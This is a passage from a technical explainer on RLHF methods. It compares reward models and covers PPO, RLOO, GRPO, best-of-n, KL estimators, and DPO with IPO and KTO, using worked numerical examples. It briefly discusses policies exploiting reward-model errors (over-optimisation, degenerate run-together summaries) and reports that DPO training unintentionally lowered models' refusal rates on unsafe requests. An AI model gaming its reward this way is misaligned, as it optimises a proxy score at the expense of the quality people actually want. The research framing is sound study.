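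A generative reward model's advantage may mostly disappear in reinforcement learning. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3B model. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but using its scores in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains. The paper attributes this to the generative model's training, which teaches it to choose a verdict rather than to rate how good an answer is. After several paragraphs of reasoning in favour of A, the probability of the verdict "A" is likely close to 1 whether A is slightly or much better.

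Some newer designs combine scalar scoring with written reasoning. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model generates the reasoning, and a second takes it as input along with the answers and gives each answer a numerical score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also combines the two. A purely scalar model still takes much less compute to run, because it doesn't generate any text before scoring an answer.

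### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Benchmarks measure accuracy because a reward model that ranks answers as people do should lead the policy towards answers they prefer. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original *RewardBench* tended to produce worse policies.

Malik and colleagues found that the value of a reward model's accuracy depends on how developers use its scores. They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which each model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16 for each prompt from seven standard tests. The models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

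*RewardBench 2* used each of 17 reward models to train an 8B policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data reached 60.3. Very weak reward models led to lower scores, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the paper's benchmark all produced policies about as good as the DPO one. The tests cover skills such as maths and instruction following, so they could have missed differences that users would notice.

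Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These reward models had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy had. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

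*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of summary of the beach post equally often, one that mentions the first date and one that doesn't. One reward model scores them 1.00 and 0.98, and gives gibberish −5. Another scores them 1 and −1 but gives gibberish 0, wrongly ranking it above the second summary. The first model ranks everything correctly, but the second initially pushes the policy towards the better summary 100 times as hard. Its mistake about gibberish does no harm as long as the policy never writes any.

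Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, how widely the scores of the policy's own answers spread around their average. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. Since the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. This might explain Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models, although they did not measure variance.

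Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a 2.8B-parameter policy. They used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, all adjusted to a common scale.

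| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than ArmoRM's scores, which had a variance of only 0.256. After one pass, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models,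 one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

A reward model needs accuracy as well as variance. In a second experiment with public reward models, the least accurate one on *RewardBench* had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most but did not produce the best answers as scored by ArmoRM. Even in the first experiment, long training with an imperfect reward model made true quality level off sooner and sometimes fall.

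The theory also fits Malik and colleagues' results for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

Developers mainly use ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, to stop a policy from exploiting one model's errors. Razin and colleagues also suggest that if one model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, another model in the ensemble may separate them better. They did not test this suggestion, which follows from the theory.

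A developer can therefore use a public benchmark to rule out poor reward models, but not to find the best one for a particular policy. Finding it requires a sample of the policy's own answers with trustworthy labels, which the developer can use to check how often each reward model ranks the answers correctly and how far apart it scores them.

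## Optimising against the reward without straying too far

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. Standard RLHF subtracts a penalty first. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the average score of its own answers minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. For a single answer, this means replacing the score with r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). An answer loses points if the policy now gives it more probability than the reference model does, and gains points if it gives it less.

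### The exact solution, with three answers

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that the same formula appears in economic models of choice, where it describes someone who seeks reward but pays a cost for departing from a default.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies these by 1, e and e², giving 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the second row of the table.

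| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, always answering C scores 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, less than the 0.70 from leaving the model unchanged. The best policy scores 1.03. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

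Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the starting model's texts had a standard deviation of 1. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* shifted its scores but did not rescale them. On its validation data, the standard deviation was 1.4 for the 2.8B reward model and 1.9 for the 6.9B one, so the same β constrained the larger policy less.

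Nobody can apply the formula directly to real text, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10²²⁵ texts of 48 tokens. Developers instead train the policy towards the solution, and probably never reach it. The reproduction used β = 0.05. If people prefer one summary to another 73% of the time, the gap between their scores is about 1. With this β, the exact solution would multiply the odds of producing the preferred summary rather than the other by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. A policy trained all the way to this solution would nearly always give the highest-scoring answer it could find.

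Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which suggests that not all the runs had converged on the exact solution. The length of training therefore also limits how far the policy drifts. To make runs comparable, they sometimes adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below.

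Solving the same formula for the reward instead of the policy leads to DPO.

### What the penalty is for

The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues gave a third purpose for their style tasks, where labellers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, cheerful. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so it helped define the task.

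The variety and the coherence both follow from the definition of KL divergence. It equals the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's answers, minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied those answers are. Lowering the divergence therefore favours varied answers that are likely under the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. In the example above, that policy always answers C.

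Ouyang and colleagues had people rate answers from models trained with different values of β. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This is good evidence that some penalty helps when the reward is a learned score, though the best value depends on the reward model's scale. It is less clear how far the penalty prevents over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit a reward model's errors without moving very far.

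### PPO, step by step

PPO comes from general reinforcement learning, where a program takes a series of actions and collects rewards. In a language model, each token is an action, which the policy chooses given the prompt and the text so far.

Each round of training begins with a batch of prompts (512 in both InstructGPT and the summarisation reproduction). The policy generates an answer to each, and the program records each token's probability at the time of sampling.

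Next, the reward model scores each complete answer, and this score counts as a reward for the last token only. Every token also receives a share of the KL penalty, equal to −β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the logarithm is 0.69, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.035 points. A summary whose logarithms add up to 14 nats, the average for the final policy in the 2020 study, would lose 0.7 points.

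A single score at the end doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore also trains a value network to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The token's advantage is how much better things went than this network predicted. Suppose the network predicts 1.0 just before the word "first" in a summary of the beach post and 1.8 just after it, and the summary receives a reward of 1.5. Ignoring the small KL penalty, one could set the advantage of "first" at 0.8, the rise in the prediction, or at 0.5, the final reward minus the earlier prediction.

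The change in prediction is less noisy, because it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote afterwards, but it is wrong whenever the value network is wrong. A setting called λ (lambda) blends it with the final result. At λ = 0 only the change in prediction counts, and at λ = 1 only the final result does. The reproduction used λ = 0.95.

Finally, the program changes the policy so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable. For each token, it maximises

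min(f × A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and f is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function holds f between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2. If a good token had probability 0.10 at sampling, the objective stops pushing it up at 0.12. If a bad token had the same probability, the objective stops pushing it down at 0.08. This clipping makes it safer to reuse each batch, and the reproduction made four passes over each one. It limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run.

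PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Ouyang and colleagues reduced memory use by using a value network with only 6B parameters, even for their 175B policy.

### Training without a value network

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem preference training doesn't have. PPO's designers wanted to prevent large, noisy updates from ruining a policy that starts out random. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the updates are less erratic. Ahmadian and colleagues also see no need to treat each token as a separate action, since only complete answers receive a score.

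The proposed alternative is REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that treats the whole answer as one action. It changes the log-probability of the answer in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, which reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. In the leave-one-out version, RLOO, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of 1.33. The two middle answers have an advantage of 0, and the worst has an advantage of −1.33.

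RLOO removes the value network, λ and clipping, but the policy has to generate several answers per prompt, which takes time. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an otherwise good summary scores low because of one invented detail, the low score counts equally against the accurate words. This averages out over many samples, since accurate words also appear in better summaries, but it may take more samples than training with a good value network.

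In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, simpler REINFORCE-style training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across two datasets and models from the Llama and Pythia families. When they varied λ in PPO, the reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no noticeable harm. The λ and clipping experiments used the reward model's score rather than human judgements, so they show how well each version optimises that score, not how good its answers are.

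Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, also replaces the value network with a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the value network is typically as large as the policy, so removing it saves a lot of memory. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

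Subtracting the average of the whole group, rather than the average of the other answers, makes almost no difference because it only multiplies every advantage by the same factor, which is three quarters in a group of four. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. For rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. They are the same for rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, whereas RLOO's advantages would be 100 times smaller for the second set than for the first.

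GRPO therefore discards the size of the gaps between a prompt's answers. This may help with a reward model that scores good and bad answers too close together, the weakness that Razin and colleagues identified. However, if the answers really are about equally good, the small gaps may be mostly errors in the reward model, and GRPO trains on them as strongly as on large gaps. The division also weakens the KL penalty on those prompts, because multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100.

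The method suits tasks where a program marks answers as right or wrong, the setting that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update for that prompt.

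Lambert stresses how alike these algorithms are. A developer can combine RLOO's baseline with PPO's clipping, for example.

### Best-of-n, which needs no training

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged and shows the user only the highest-scoring of n answers from the reference model. This procedure is still a policy, because it gives each answer some probability of being the one shown, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model:

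KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula can be derived by giving each answer a rank u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected answers gives the formula.

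The derivation assumes that no two answers tie and that no single answer has a noticeable probability. If either assumption fails, the formula is an upper bound. With the three answers from the earlier example and n = 16, the procedure shows C 97% of the time, and its KL divergence is 1.47 nats rather than the formula's 1.84. The true value can't be 1.84, because even always answering C gives a divergence of only 1.61 nats.

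Best-of-n achieves a high reward for its KL divergence. With the same three answers and n = 2, its average reward is 1.11 at 0.14 nats, compared with 1.13 for the exact solution at that distance. But the distance grows very slowly with n. By the formula, reaching the 14 nats of the 2020 summarisation policy would take about 3.3 million answers per prompt. The trained policy was not necessarily as good as the best of 3.3 million, because training can also move a policy in ways that don't improve its score.

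Best-of-n requires generating n answers to every prompt, whereas a trained policy generates only one. It is therefore most useful for testing a reward model, or when a few answers matter a lot. A developer can also train the policy on the answers that best-of-n selects, as in RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO did better than RAFT, which does not train on the answers it discards.

### Details that decide whether PPO works

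*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists more than 20 practical choices behind its reproduction of the 2020 summarisation results. Several concern the token that marks the end of an answer. Programmers often also use this token as padding, to bring the texts in a batch to the same length. Because training ignores padding, it then ignores the end token too, so the supervised model never learns to stop and its summaries tend to run on. The reproduction avoided this by using a separate padding token.

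The reproduction always sampled 53 tokens and cut the text at the first end token. An answer without an end token has no valid score, so the reproduction gave it a fixed reward of −1. This teaches the policy to finish within the limit as long as ordinary summaries score above −1, which isn't guaranteed at the start of training. In one of the paper's examples, a summary by the supervised 1B model scored −3.4.

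The researchers also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time it runs. The ratio f then differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

They started the value network as a copy of the reward model, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had done. That paper also kept the value network's parameters entirely separate from the policy's, because the value network's early updates can otherwise partially destroy what the policy learned in pretraining.

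Another option is to divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, a step called reward whitening. This made the reproduction's summaries shorter and less often preferred, but the difference in preference mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length. The reasons for using dropout and the end-token rule are convincing, but the reproduction doesn't include similar comparisons for them, so the size of their effect is unknown.

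With these choices and a single learning rate for all three stages, GPT-3.5 as judge preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 1B runs were less reliable. Of four with different random seeds, two ended about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran the words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The optimisation had still worked, since both runs achieved a higher penalised reward. At β = 0.05, a distance of 85 nats subtracts only 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores had risen by more than that.

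In ordinary runs, the policy changes much less than a large KL divergence might suggest. In a token-by-token comparison, most tokens in the trained models' summaries were the ones the original pretrained model would have ranked first, and the changes were mainly at the beginning and end of the summary.

### Mixing in pretraining text

The KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to the training prompts, so a model can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still get worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues saw this on public benchmarks and added a third term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. They multiplied this term by 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time.

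The table compares models with 175B parameters that received no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
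| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised performance on HellaSwag above its original level. It helped little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had caused most of the decline.

Raising β did not work as well as the mixing. With a 1.3B model, the team raised β from its usual 0.02 to 2 and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The mixing also made training more stable. Without it, the smaller models' runs diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Even with the mixing, though, the 1.3B model's scores on both benchmarks fell slightly below GPT-3's after training on twice the usual number of answers.

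### How to estimate the penalty, and whether to keep it

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. K1 is the logarithm of a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. K3 is s − 1 − log s, where s is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's.

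Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.29 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.05. When weighted by the policy's probabilities, K1 and K3 both average 0.105, the true KL divergence. K3 is never negative and varies less, so many developers prefer it.

An estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and which answers the policy writes, but putting the estimate directly into the loss accounts only for the first effect. For K1, this first effect averages exactly zero, so putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training 7B and 8B models on maths problems.

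| Estimator | Where it goes | Average direction of the update | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward, as in PPO | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss, as in GRPO | Wrong | Stable |

K3 in the loss is stable because it amounts to a different but sensible penalty, the KL divergence at each token with the two models' roles swapped. It still produced worse models than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, K1's average relative improvement over K3 was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Because the pattern reverses between the models, it is hard to say which kind of task benefits more. But K1 in the reward did better on every task, and this correct version needs no extra computation, so it is the better default.

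In these experiments, a smaller β generally gave better results. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks switch the penalty off entirely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on maths problems, omits the penalty from its objective.

Even on such tasks, the penalty can keep training stable. Large training runs often save time by training the policy on answers from a slightly older version of itself. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4B model on arithmetic puzzles this way, runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stayed stable. They note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap, so the penalty is not the only remedy.

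None of these experiments used human preferences. One of the main reasons for the penalty is that a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like those the reward model was trained on. That reason doesn't apply to a program that checks a final number, which is equally reliable however far the policy has moved. The poor ratings that people gave InstructGPT models at β = 0 are more relevant evidence for preference training, and they favour keeping the penalty.

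## Training directly on preference pairs: DPO and its variants

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective can't be computed for real text because Z(x) is intractable. DPO doesn't require Z(x), because it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when two answers are compared.

### The derivation

The derivation has four steps. It starts from the exact solution, the best policy for a reward r and a penalty weight β:

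π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Third, subtract the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels.

Finally, put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy being trained, π, in place of π*:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

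In DPO, each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), which is positive when the policy makes the answer more probable than the reference model does. In ordinary reward modelling, these terms would be scores from a separate network.

In the three-answer example, the implicit reward recovers the differences between the true rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policy's implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is about 1.03. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this works for essentially any reward. Shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the right constant turns them into the implicit rewards of some policy, and the shift doesn't change the preference probabilities.

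Each training step therefore needs only the log-probabilities of two existing answers under the policy and the reference model, so the policy generates no text during training.

### What a training step does

Each step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front of it is the predicted probability of the wrong choice, as in reward-model training. It is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.007 once the chosen answer leads by 5. The paper's experiments suggest that this weighting matters, because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

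Suppose β = 0.1, and compare two policies that training might produce from the same pair.

| | Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Policy 2 | −3 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 for Policy 1 and 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 for Policy 2. The loss is therefore the same, even though Policy 1 raises the chosen answer's probability to about seven times its original value and Policy 2 cuts it to about a twentieth. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers.

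### Likelihood displacement

Outcomes like Policy 2 are common. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other answers must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, such as the same summary in slightly different words, but catastrophic if they are much worse.

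Earlier researchers had attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to long answers, large datasets or the models' limited capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

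| Model | Training preference | Probability of the chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

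A model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable when its vector matches the model's internal state better. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes that state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose one coordinate measures how affirmative a word is, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −1.5. No minus Never is then +0.5 on that coordinate, so the push also favours Yes. The more the chosen and rejected answers have in common, the more of the chosen answer's vector the subtraction removes.

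For longer answers, Razin and colleagues scored the similarity of the two answers in a pair using the model's internal states as it processed them. They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of similarity. In every model, training on more similar pairs made the chosen answers' probabilities fall further, while training on the least similar pairs made them rise. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this displacement.

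Most worryingly, DPO made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests when it was used to train them to refuse. Both models already refused most such requests. The researchers sampled two answers to each request from each model and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. On the training prompts, DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on new prompts. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so an automatic reward model chose the preferred one. Most pairs therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and some probability shifted from refusals to compliant answers.

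Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also prevented it, but raised refusals less. DPO has improved instruction following in many models, and the researchers think displacement is often benign in that setting, so the result doesn't mean that DPO usually causes such a drop. It shows the danger of forcing a choice between two equally good answers, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that near-tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse.

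### Does DPO do the same as RLHF?

The derivation proves a theorem about the best possible policy under the DPO and RLHF objectives. It seems to show that DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF with less work. The theorem is usually stated with four assumptions: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy is expressive enough, the data cover the answers that matter, and training continues to the optimum.

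Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF with a learned reward model have the same optimum even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some set of finite scores fits the data best. This holds because any reward's Bradley–Terry loss equals the DPO loss of the best policy for that reward. If people's choices form a cycle, both methods reach the same compromise, which may be wrong.

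The condition about finite scores often fails. Most datasets contain one vote per pair, so every recorded preference looks unanimous. Even with three votes per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer will get all three about half the time. For a unanimous preference, the best-fitting gap between scores is infinite, and the best policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because its reward model underfits. The reward model's scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

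The expressiveness premise is that some setting of the model's parameters produces the ideal policy. Han and colleagues need this assumption for their theory of how to choose pairs. Likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen answer less probable, is indirect evidence that real models are less flexible. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a small DPO step on one pair would always make the chosen answer more probable. In a language model, answers share parameters, so changing one changes others. RLHF's policy has the same limit, but its reward model is a separate network and may be a different size. The two methods therefore generalise differently from the same labels, and neither is necessarily closer to what people want.

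The problem is easier to see when the comparisons don't cover every answer. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, β is 1, and judges compare only the first two, choosing the first two times in three. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first answer is twice as probable as the second. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 achieve this, but so do 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. The DPO loss is the same for both, although their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.20 and 0.94 nats. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for their own loss, and the argument carries over to DPO because both losses depend on the same ratio.) In RLHF, a policy that drifted towards the third answer would generate it during training, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would discourage the drift.

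Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that states this difference generally. Offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the answers of every policy training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's answers. RLHF can also fail if the reward model is wrong about the uncovered answers, but the reward model at least provides an estimate for them.

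DPO's designers intended the pairs to come from the reference model, but in public datasets they rarely do. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the summarisation pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, supervised model. The dialogue pairs came from an unknown model, so the researchers made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This brings the reference model closer to the data but does not add answers that the dataset lacks.

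Training DPO to its optimum is neither usual nor desirable. When every pair has a single label, the loss can keep falling as the margins grow, so developers stop after a few passes over the data. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum. Stopping early can therefore leave the model at either Policy 1 or Policy 2. PPO also stops short of its optimum, but it measures and penalizes the policy's divergence throughout the run.

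The equivalence is therefore a good reason to try DPO, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular run will turn out. Comparing the two methods in practice takes experiments, and the result depends heavily on whether training uses new answers generated during training.

### IPO: when preferences look certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace DPO's trouble with unanimous preferences to the log-odds scale. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. They propose maximising the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. The resulting method is identity preference optimisation (IPO), with the loss

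(log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ has the same role as β. DPO rewards any increase in the gap, but IPO sets a target. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. Policies 1 and 2 both have a gap of 7 nats, so IPO would pull them back.

The difference is clearest when two answers start out equally probable and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimal policy gives the first answer every time, for any β. IPO's optimal policy gives it 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, so the developer can still control how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained toy policies with three answers and one vote per pair. DPO always converged on the unbeaten answer, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. These experiments used no language model, so they show that DPO has this fault and that IPO corrects it, but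 not how much either matters for real text.

IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement. Policies 1 and 2 have the same IPO loss, just as they have the same DPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that both methods control the ratio between the two answers but not how far each answer moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement when they trained with IPO.

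A fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes that answer more probable than the chosen one. With τ = 0.1, the threshold is 5 nats, and a long chosen answer can easily trail a short rejected one by more than that, since each extra token lowers its probability. Any KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's behaviour, but this means that a low loss is not evidence of a correct ranking.

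### KTO: when the labels don't come in pairs

Users of a chatbot often mark a single answer as good or bad, and DPO can't use such labels without a second answer to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for them. They named it Kahneman–Tversky optimisation after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Writing s for log(π / π_ref), the loss is

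λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s − z₀))) for a desirable answer,

λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))) for an undesirable one.

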